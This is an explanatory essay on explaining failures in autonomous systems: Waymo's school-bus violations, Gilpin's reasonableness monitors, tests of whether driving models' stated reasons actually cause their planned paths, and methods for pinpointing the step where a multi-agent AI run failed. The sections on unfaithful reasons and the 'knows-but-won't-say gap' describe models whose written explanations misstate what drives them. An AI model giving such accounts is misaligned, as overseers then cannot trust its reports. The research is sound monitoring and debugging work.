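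The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car then passed the bus. The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed it.

The NTSB's preliminary report gives the order of events but no probable cause, so the trade magazine School Bus Fleet was wrong to run the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant's answer was certainly wrong, and it was probably a but-for cause, since a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The report does not explain the assistant's mistake. The video may have been late or unclear, or something may have blocked the view. The question was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean either that this was not a school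 bus or that its signals were off.

The system's design also mattered, because Waymo's software let one wrong answer from a remote assistant release a car that had correctly stopped. A rule that the car must stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies, might have prevented the violation. If the software had recognised the stop arms and the assistant's answer overrode it, the fault lay in how the software combined the two. If the software had missed the stop arms, its recognition failed too, and the rule would not have helped. The NTSB has not published what the cameras detected, so we know the assistant's answer was wrong but not which other components failed.

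Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to clear the way for the bus. The November fix may have worked as Waymo intended that morning, since the car waited until it got an answer. But the cameras on the bus would still have recorded a Waymo car that stopped and then drove on, much as they had in October.

The fix may even have made such events more common. A car that drives off early to clear the way leaves before a remote assistant's mistake can affect it. Once Waymo had removed that fault, more cars might have waited long enough to act on such a mistake. This is only a possibility, because Waymo has not published how often remote assistants were involved before the fix.

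### What the later violations show

If Waymo's diagnosis was complete and its fix removed the fault from every car, the violations should have stopped on 17 November 2025. They continued, so the diagnosis or the fix was incomplete. The later violations do not show that the diagnosis was wrong, because the software may have been driving cars past buses to clear the way and also had other faults that Waymo had not found or had not repaired.

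If the violations had stopped, that result would have had the same weakness as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, because Waymo's update also included "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

NHTSA stated that most incidents came after the fix, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. The fault that Waymo described affected most of the fleet for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 40 incidents in ten school weeks before the fix and 60 in thirty school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have halved, even though most incidents came after the fix.

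The Austin district's count rose by five in the roughly eight weeks between 20 November and mid-January, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 violations a week. At that earlier rate, eight full weeks of school would produce about 12 violations, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2 per cent, assuming violations occur independently. But the period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the buses ran in only five of those weeks, the expected number falls to 7.5, and five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time even without any improvement. The evidence for a partial repair therefore depends heavily on how many days the buses ran.

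The public counts also don't match NHTSA's. School officials had reported about 25 violations in the two cities by around the time the fix was complete. By the end of January they had reported about eight more, three of them in Atlanta, where the total had reached nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Even with the March violation, most of the publicly reported cases date from before the fix. NHTSA must have been counting a different set of incidents, probably including many that Waymo supplied, since Bot Mutiny reports that the confidential figures include the manufacturer's count. It is therefore important to know how each incident came to light, because later incidents would be over-represented if Waymo got better at finding violations in its own recordings after autumn 2025.

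At least five explanations for the later incidents remain open, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The fix did not fully remove the fault Waymo described | Logs from updated cars show the software driving on to clear the way for a bus |
| The software has other faults, such as missing the bus's signals | Recordings show active signals that the software did not register |
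| Remote assistants give wrong answers | A car waits, gets a wrong answer and then drives on |
| Waymo or the schools got better at detecting violations | The same search method, applied to recordings from before and after the fix, finds no rise |
| The cars met more school buses | Violations rise only in proportion to encounters with stopped buses |

Some evidence already points to faults other than the one in the recall. Waymo first said that the signals in the Atlanta event were not visible to the car. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December 2025 to review data collection on the buses' light patterns. That would be an odd thing to study if the only problem were cars that recognised the signals and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's cars may also have been driving more, since its December recall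 covered 3,067 vehicles and another recall filing with NHTSA (2026), from June, covered 3,871. More driving could explain a higher count, but not why a car with the fix would pass a bus at all.

Before the NTSB opened its investigation, NHTSA had already asked for most of the data it would need to separate these explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it asked for the software version, how Waymo had learned of the incident, when the car had contacted remote assistance, and video of the assistant's involvement. It also asked for reconstructions showing the car's planned path alongside the paths it had predicted for other road users. But the request covered only incidents up to the date of the letter, 16 days after Waymo completed the fix, so NHTSA would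 need the same records for the following year.

With those records, Waymo could also run counterfactual tests by replaying a later incident with the features for clearing the way switched off, or the morning of 12 January with the assistant's answer changed to "Yes". If the outcome changed, Waymo would have identified a cause of that particular violation, which it cannot do by counting violations across the fleet.

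Waymo has had a similar problem on freeways. According to the June recall filing on construction zones, Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways on 25 June. In November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

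### Waymo's reply

Waymo has responded mainly with claims about how often its cars fail, not why. In December 2025 it said the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*, 2025). In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the comparison to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He said that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, that none of the events under investigation involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year.

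The claim may be true, but these figures don't establish it. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year. If human drivers committed 10,000, that would be about half a per cent of the combined total. Waymo's cars would then have done better than human drivers before the fix only if they accounted for more than about half a per cent of encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo has not published that share. Its Safety Board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them.

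An Austin school police official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that the Waymos "were not learning". Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can repeat a fault across the fleet until engineers find it. Engineers could not work out what to repair from a low average rate of violations.

Waymo responded to the recall query by saying it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation does not always lead to a citation. If the violations have stopped, a change Waymo made after November 2025 may be responsible. Waymo has not said which changes it made, so outsiders still can't tell what the recall missed.

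## An architecture in which a car's subsystems explain their errors

In the Tempe and Waymo investigations, people had to work out afterwards what each part of the car had done. Leilani Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), proposed that the car should produce that account itself. In the thesis's architecture, called ADE, software checks each subsystem's output, records a reason for accepting or rejecting it, and compares the reasons when subsystems conflict. Gilpin meant these explanations mainly for the car's own software, which could use them to decide which subsystem to trust, but people can read them too.

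### Explaining a skid from a log

Gilpin first wrote a program that explained a drive after it ended. She and a colleague, B. Z. Yuan, built a simulated car in a video-game engine, drove it around a model of a motorway junction and made it skid. The simulation produced a log like one recorded from a real car's internal network, with brake, steering and wheel readings every five milliseconds.

The program picked out intervals in which something changed, such as braking during a turn. It turned the readings into descriptions such as "increasing" or "decreasing" and passed them to two models. One represented how the brakes, steering and engine affect each other, and the other represented the forces on the wheels. For the skid, the program reported that the force on the rear wheels had exceeded the limit of their grip, inferred that the tyres had lost friction with the road, and noted that the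 accelerometer readings were consistent with this.

Engineers understand brakes and tyres well enough to write down how one affects the other, so each step of this account matches a relation that someone can check. The account had gaps because the two models were separate and could not distinguish slowing caused by the brakes from slowing caused by a hill. Nobody can write down such relations for a vision network, so Gilpin treated the network as a black box and checked its output.

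### Reasonableness monitors

A reasonableness monitor is a program wrapped around one subsystem. It turns the subsystem's output into a symbolic description, compares the description with commonsense facts and rules, and reports whether the output is reasonable and why.

Suppose a vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor picks out the actor and the verb, then matches "cross" to a basic act of moving, one of a handful of physical acts that Gilpin took from the linguist Roger Schank. It looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and finds that a mailbox is an object. A rule allows only people, animals and vehicles to move by themselves, so the monitor rejects the report and cites that rule as the reason. If the report adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a storm can push an object along.

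Lidar produces distances instead of words, so another program first converts the distances into descriptions of an object's size, position and movement. Gilpin used a script to extract 221 candidate rules for driving decisions from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and kept 90 of them.

She tested the vision monitor on 100 descriptions she had written herself, half of them reasonable, and it judged 82 correctly. ConceptNet caused 14 of the 18 errors and the sentence parser caused the other four. In one case the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street, because ConceptNet classed a hamburger as food and food as an animal. The deduction was valid but a premise was false. Anyone reading the reasons can find that premise and delete it, which an engineer can't do with a network's weights.

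The driving monitor got all 24 test cases right. The cases covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements and a pedestrian being present or absent, so the result shows little more than that the program applied its rules.

Gilpin also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). The average rating was 3.94. The ratings measure persuasiveness, and an explanation can persuade people without being accurate. Gilpin warns in a later chapter of the thesis that relying on human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

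### The explanation synthesizer and its argument tree

When the monitors' conclusions conflict, a program called the explanation synthesizer decides between them using a list of priorities: passenger safety, then the passenger's sense of safety, then comfort, then efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. Under her rules a passenger is safe if two conditions hold from one moment to the next:

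- the car keeps the same speed and direction;
- no object is a threat, meaning that it is moving, near the car and large.

The synthesizer works backwards from "the passenger is safe" to every fact it would have to verify. This produces an argument tree with the conclusion at the top and the subsystems' facts at the bottom. A user can ask which facts support a conclusion, or change a fact and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, if lidar had reported a small object instead of a large one, the object would no longer count as a threat.

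This is a reliable but-for test of the synthesizer's verdict because the tree is the calculation that produced it. The test can establish that the synthesizer would have reached a different verdict, but not what caused a crash, because whether the car would then have stopped depends on everything else in the car.

The verdict also depends on the quality of the rules, which Gilpin wrote by hand. Read literally, her definition of a threat excludes a lorry parked in the lane, because the lorry isn't moving. It covers pedestrians only as large moving objects that might endanger the passenger.

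In a separate experiment, Gilpin let a small robot car add to its own rules as it drove past coloured cones that stood for traffic lights. The monitor logged an error when red came straight after green, but when this kept happening, the program added a rule that allowed it. A car that learned this way could accept a persistent fault as normal, and Gilpin concluded that a person would have to verify rules for more complex driving.

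### The Tempe crash in ADE

Gilpin recreated the Tempe crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the logs. The "tactics" subsystem in her model covers the brakes, steering and power.

| Subsystem | Evidence | Monitor's verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | labels switch between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | unreasonable: nothing connects the three labels except that such things can be in the same place | discount |
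| Lidar | a large moving object | reasonable | avoid the object |
| Tactics | the car has driven fast and straight for ten seconds | reasonable | proceed |

The lidar evidence satisfied the definition of a threat, so the synthesizer prioritized lidar over vision. It concluded that the car should "veer and slow down" because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

That is a sensible conclusion, but Gilpin supplied much of the evidence by hand. The crash data were not public, and CARLA could not simulate a person pushing a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data to allow for the bicycle's length and wrote in the changing vision labels. Her shorter paper on the same architecture, *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, reports repeating the simulated crash three times with consistent results, but the repeats can't show whether the evidence resembled what Uber's software had.

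ADE's explanation of the crash differs from the NTSB's later account in one important respect. Gilpin relied on the preliminary report and blamed the crash on an unresolved disagreement between vision and lidar, but in the later timeline the changing labels in the last five seconds came from lidar data. ADE's explanation also omits the deleted tracking history and the delay on braking. ADE found a conflict between two subsystems because Gilpin had built that conflict into the simulation.

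A monitor on the labels Uber's system actually produced could still have helped, because it would have flagged the switching between labels, which Uber's own software treated as routine. By the NTSB's figures, even a monitor that waited for all three labels would have had about half a second to act before full braking could no longer stop the car. The monitor would have explained why the labels were unreasonable together, but not why the classifier produced them.

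### Errors added to real driving data

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore in which every object has a correct label. She randomly picked about half the objects in each snapshot, then swapped their labels or changed their recorded sizes. The table gives averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

| How ADE handled conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
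|---|---|---|---|
| reported every monitor's error, with no synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| always preferred one arbitrarily chosen subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| used the passenger-safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The synthesizer clearly helped. However, each row adds up to 100 per cent, so the false alarms are a share of all objects, and only about half of those were labelled correctly. ADE therefore raised a false alarm on nearly one in ten correctly labelled objects. If one label in a hundred were wrong on a real road, which would still be a high error rate, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

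One example in the thesis is more worrying than the averages. Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the monitor correctly found the object too tall for a cone. But according to the output, the system then ignored objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian stood. A car that ignores a real object because its label is wrong repeats a version of Uber's mistake.

### Explanations in a working car

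*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes explanations that reached further into a car's planning software, tested in a real car with a safety driver. A network called CW-Net displayed the concepts behind the planner's decisions as percentages. When the car stopped beside a pick-up and drop-off area, the driver assumed the area was the reason, but the display showed that the concept "Close to another vehicle" was active. When the driver then engaged self-driving away from the parked vehicles, the concept's activation fell and the car moved off.

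This was a useful counterfactual test because the explanation was right and the driver's obvious guess was wrong. But moving the car changes more than its distance from other vehicles, so a single trial doesn't rule out every other cause.

### Driving models that state reasons in words

Developers have since trained driving models to explain their decisions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text and a planned path for the car. It might write "slow down for the red traffic light" and then plan a path along which the car slows down. NVIDIA trained one such model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on "Chain of Causation" examples. Each example links a driving decision only to the factors that motivated it and leaves out anything that happened later in the video.

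Such examples teach a model what a good causal explanation looks like, but the explanation it gives may still be wrong about the model itself. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text.

The simplest check is whether the text is true and the path agrees with it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a later NVIDIA model. They rejected 50 of the reasons, 43 of them because the images didn't support the text, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reasons they accepted, 26 came with a path that didn't match.

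These mismatches are worth detecting because seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built software to detect mismatches automatically. The software amounts to a reasonableness monitor for a model that writes its own reasons. They chose scenes for variety, so these figures don't give the model's error rate on ordinary roads.

Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its planned path is still not evidence that one caused the other. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They show that a faithful model's reasons must be consistent with its actions, but that a model can give consistent reasons while computing the path some other way. They also compared versions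 of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The added training often improved the planned path even where the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

Two groups ran the causal test by replacing a model's text, keeping the images the same and having the model recompute its path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber's AV Labs, 2026) used the CARLA simulator. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real driving.

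Both groups checked that replacing text did not itself change the path. Nguyen and colleagues put each model's own words back in and found no change. Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared what was left with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

| Model | Does the stated reason match the path? | Does changing the reason change the path? |
|---|---|---|
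| ORION | usually: 74 to 100 per cent, depending on scene and distance (Nguyen and colleagues) | yes, but shuffled words work as well as real sentences (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 stated lefts and rights in one dataset (Manalu and colleagues) | a little: at most about a tenth of the effect of blanking the cameras (Manalu and colleagues) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 stated lefts and rights (Manalu and colleagues) | more: up to about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras (Manalu and colleagues) |

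The reason that ORION gave for braking was not why it braked, because the text influenced the car regardless of its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had made the model brake and inserted it throughout another run. It shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by nearly twice as much. ORION's reasons would still have looked the most trustworthy to anyone who only compared them with its driving.

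With Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the inserted text did affect the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, although the road was empty, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the insertion. The true effect is probably smaller, because images from the CARLA simulator look unlike the real footage NVIDIA trained the model on, and text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak. Manalu and colleagues used real footage, so their figure of "about a fifth" is the better guide.

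Alpamayo's poor score on left and right should also be treated with some caution, because Manalu and colleagues counted a path as "left" or "right" by where it ended. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left may still end up on the left. Yu and colleagues had the same problem, and their software became more accurate when they measured paths against the lane instead of from the car's starting position. Some of the 84 apparent contradictions may therefore be due to ordinary bends in the road.

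Manalu and colleagues also edited out of the images objects that a model had named in its reasons. The new text never mentioned a missing object as if it were still there, which suggests that the models were describing what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and found that its path did not change. This conflicts with the larger experiments, but it is weak evidence against them because it comes from a single scene. The paper's main test asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what would affect a car's behaviour, and found almost no relation between a model's score and the accuracy of its planned paths.

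The single scene may also be a real exception. Nguyen and colleagues found that the influence of Alpamayo's text depended on how prominent the relevant object was in the images, so the stated reason may affect the same model's path on an empty road but not in front of an obvious obstacle. An investigator who finds "slowing for the pedestrian" in a crashed car's log therefore can't rely on the text's average influence. The investigator has to change the text and recompute the path on the images from that crash, using the version of the model that was driving.

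## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

An investigator of a driving model can change one stated reason and recompute one path. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, so the investigator first has to work out which of them to change. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this is harder than debugging an ordinary program. A program often stops with an error message where it went wrong, but an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose effects appear only many steps later.

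Automated failure attribution uses software to find the step that caused a run to fail. The software receives the run's trajectory, which is the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Many agent systems divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer, so the software also has to identify the agent that took the step.

### The earliest decisive step

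Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task and defined its target by a counterfactual test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the system carry on from there. Call the new run τ(t). Step t is a decisive error if the new run succeeds, and the target is the earliest such step:

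t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ(t)) = 1 }

Suppose a user asks a team of three agents how much the Leeds office spent on couriers in March 2026. The right answer is £2,310.

| Step | Agent | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks Finder for the March courier invoices | |
| 2 | Finder | lists the invoice folder | one file for March 2025, one for March 2026 |
| 3 | Finder | opens the 2025 file | passes it on as "the March invoices" |
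| 4 | Planner | asks Analyst for the Leeds total | |
| 5 | Analyst | runs a script | error: no column called "office" |
| 6 | Analyst | changes the column name to "site" and runs the script again | £1,840 |
| 7 | Planner | reports £1,840 to the user | wrong answer |

The only error message comes at step 5, but a correct script there would have produced the same wrong total. If Finder had opened the 2026 file at step 3, the answer would have been right. Planner could also have corrected the answer by checking the year at step 4, but step 3 came first, so an annotator would probably label step 3.

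Step accuracy is the share of trajectories for which the software identifies the exact step that was labelled. Agent accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right agent. In this example, a guess of step 2 would have the right agent but the wrong step, and a guess of step 5 would have both wrong.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed trajectories from 127 systems. Software generated 126 of these systems, and each supplied one trajectory. Those trajectories average nine steps, while the other 58 average 29. The longer ones come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each trajectory, settling their answers over several rounds, so the labels are expert opinions about what a corrected run would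 have done.

The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a language model to find the step:

- all at once: the model reads the whole trajectory and names the agent and step;
- step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be an error;
- binary search: the model says which half of the trajectory contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

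Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, report the step accuracy of each strategy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, alongside random guessing.

| Strategy | Short trajectories | Long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| all at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the step in the short trajectories with every strategy. It was much better at naming the agent. When it read the whole trajectory at once, it named the right agent 52 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a random guess.

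A model can do worse than chance if something consistently leads it to pick the wrong step, as error messages probably do. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. Those later steps look worse than the click that caused them.

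### Scores in late 2026

Three papers from October 2026 report much better results on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, and the method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use the activations of a model that reads the trajectory.

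| Method | Short trajectories | Long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The best methods therefore find the labelled step in about half of the short trajectories and a little over a third of the long ones. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods, because most of the test sets were small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long trajectories, in which case a single long trajectory would change the score by 3.6 percentage points. SOAP's test set was about the same size, and only ReCast's covered nearly the whole benchmark.

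On the long trajectories, models still identify the right agent much more often than the right step. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82 per cent of them and the right step in 36 per cent. Knowing the agent narrows the search, but if it is a browsing agent, a developer may still have 20 steps to check.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Ge and colleagues' method, FAMAS, adapts a way of finding bugs in ordinary programs, where a line that runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones is suspect. FAMAS runs the failed task 20 more times. A language model turns each trajectory into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups the entries that mean the same thing, so that two searches with slightly different wording count as one action. FAMAS then scores each action that occurred in the original failure. The core of the score is

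K = ½ [ F / N + F / (F + S) ]

where N is the number of failed runs, F is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and S is the number of successful runs that contain it.

In one Who&When task, agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. A badly worded web search at step 3 returned the wrong results, and the agents repeated the mistake at step 21. Between those steps, an agent tried to read a file and got a "file not found" error. A prompted model identified the file error as the cause of the failure. Ge and colleagues show four reruns in which no agent tried to read the file. The runs that failed contained the bad search, and the runs that succeeded used a better one.

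For example, suppose 14 of the 21 runs fail, and the bad search appears in 12 of those and in one successful run. Its score is ½ (12/14 + 12/13), or 0.89. The file error appears only in the original run, so its score is much lower, at ½ (1/14 + 1/1), or 0.54. But the opening plan, which is harmless, appears in every run and scores ½ (14/14 + 14/21), or 0.83, only slightly below the search.

FAMAS multiplies K by further weights, one of which depends on how often the action occurs in the original failure. At the default setting, a second occurrence raises that weight from 1 to about 7.6. Repetition can therefore count for far more than the comparison between failed and successful runs, which is meant to be the basis of the method.

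FAMAS reached 29 per cent step accuracy overall and 41 per cent on the long trajectories, which is higher than anything in the table of 2026 results. The figures aren't comparable, though, because FAMAS identifies a type of action and doesn't have to distinguish step 3 from step 21. It took 105 minutes per failure on average.

FAMAS can only rank suspected causes, however well it scores. Agents retry more often in runs that are already going wrong, so retries will correlate with failure whether or not they cause it.

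### Checking each step against generated constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only the failed run. It resembles Gilpin's reasonableness monitors, except that a language model writes the rules. The system first derives general constraints from the agent's tool descriptions and any policy document. At each step, it then adds constraints based on the task and what has happened so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to the step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. Ordinary code checks the simple assertions and a language model checks the rest.

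In one run, a shop assistant told a customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx counted the options in the tool's output, got a different number, and recorded the violation with the evidence. For the courier invoices, the guard might be "this step opens an invoice file" and the assertion "the file covers March 2026", which step 3 violates. Another model reads the violations and the trajectory, then picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It can disregard a violation as irrelevant.

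Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed trajectories that they had labelled themselves. In the abstract, they report a 75 per cent average improvement in finding the step over an adapted version of the Who&When method. A fairer comparison is with the same judge, GPT-5, reading the same trajectories without AgentRx's evidence.

| Source of trajectories | GPT-5 alone | Best AgentRx version |
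|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, from Who&When | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| mixed, from two earlier datasets | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The violations clearly helped with the retail runs, where many of the constraints came from a written policy. On the 44 Magentic-One trajectories, the gain was equivalent to less than two trajectories. Scores were high on Flash, an agent system that diagnoses recurring faults in cloud services, in large part because its trajectories are short, with a median of three steps.

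AgentRx's main advantage is that a person can check its evidence. The cheaper version costs 18 cents per trajectory, while a human annotator needs about 22 minutes. But a violation can be real without being the cause of the failure. In one run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned on that basis, while AgentRx pointed to a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the service's endpoint was faulty, but most of the violations AgentRx reported concerned how the agent had made the query.

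### Reading a model's activations

ReCast scores each step without giving a reason. It uses activations from a separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, as that model processes the finished trajectory, so they are not evidence of what the agent that failed was computing at the time.

For each step, ReCast averages the model's activations over the step's text. It keeps eight of the model's 64 layers, chosen partly for how consistently the labelled steps differ there from the others. It then describes the step by its pattern of activations in those layers and by its deviation from the average step in successful runs. A small network takes these descriptions for the whole trajectory and scores every step. Jin and colleagues trained the network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, so that the labelled step would get the highest score and look unlike the rest.

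ReCast's output is most useful as a shortlist. On 85 trajectories from another benchmark, TraceElephant, it ranked the labelled step first 36 per cent of the time and in its top five 78 per cent of the time. It scored 91 per cent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other trajectories from the same collection. That benchmark also seems easier, since GPT-5.6 Luna prompted step by step got 64 per cent on it, compared with 32 per cent on the short Who&When trajectories.

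SOAP addresses downstream contamination more directly. It first scores how unusual each step's activations are, then checks the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. If an unusual step draws heavily on an earlier one, SOAP adds part of the later step's score to the earlier step's. A run of failed retries therefore raises the score of the click that led to them. This correction is sensible, but attention is only a rough guide to which steps depended on which.

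Zheng and colleagues used activations to investigate why prompted models are so poor at attribution. They trained linear probes on seven small open models. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a step, and was trained to give a high score to steps labelled as causing the failure. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in 14 per cent of the short trajectories, while a probe on its activations found it in 48 per cent. On the long trajectories, the figures were 7 and 29 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

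They then tried to close the gap with "grafting". They looked for attention heads (small units that move information between positions in the text) that tend to focus on the labelled step, and for other heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. During a new run, they took a vote among the first group and pushed the second towards the winning step. This raised Qwen 7B's score to 30 per cent on the short trajectories and 11 per cent on the long ones.

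I would not yet call this knowledge. The researchers chose the probes' weights and the locating heads using labelled trajectories from the same benchmark, which the prompted models never had, so a probe could have learned patterns in the labels. Jin and colleagues' baselines show such patterns, with the first step being the labelled one in 16 per cent of short trajectories but only 2 per cent of long ones. A classifier given only each step's position and agent would show how much this matters, but Zheng and colleagues compare their probes only with prompts. Grafting also writes the researchers' vote into the answer, so its success shows that the vote is better than what the model writes unaided. That is still useful, because it means a model's written answer can be a poor summary of the information in its activations.

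### Editing a step and rerunning

Unlike these methods, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes steps to see what happens, though only to make training data. It gives an "analyser" model the failed trajectory, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting from the first step, the analyser proposes a small correction to one step at a time, without giving the answer away, and the system reruns everything after that step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. AgenTracer also corrupts steps in successful runs and labels the corrupted step if the rerun fails.

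This produced more than 2,000 labelled trajectories from six agent systems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for identifying the right step and the right agent. Jin and colleagues list its step accuracy on Who&When as 37 per cent for short trajectories and 21 per cent for long ones. Although its training labels came from experiments, the model only reads the trajectory of a new failure and predicts the step responsible, without testing that prediction.

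The labels can be wrong by chance, because the published procedure accepts a single successful rerun. Suppose a rerun from any point has a 20 per cent chance of success even if the correction changes nothing important. If five harmless steps come before the decisive one, the chance that at least one of their reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the search would then stop at a harmless step. Rerunning several times with both the original and the corrected action would fix this.

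Other methods edit and rerun in order to diagnose a particular failure. One is DoVer, which Zheng and colleagues describe as checking hypotheses about a failure by intervention. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, spell out a procedure of this kind:

1. Run the task repeatedly until there is one success and one failure.
2. Have a language model split both runs into small steps, match the steps that do the same thing, and record which earlier steps each one depends on.
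3. Walk back from the successful run's answer to a step that both runs share. The unmatched steps that follow it in the failed run are the candidates.
4. Edit each candidate and rerun what comes after it. If a rerun succeeds, name that step as the root cause; if none does, walk further back.

A successful run of the courier task would open the 2026 file where the failed run opened the 2025 file. Step 3 would therefore be a natural candidate, and the rerun would test whether it caused the failure.

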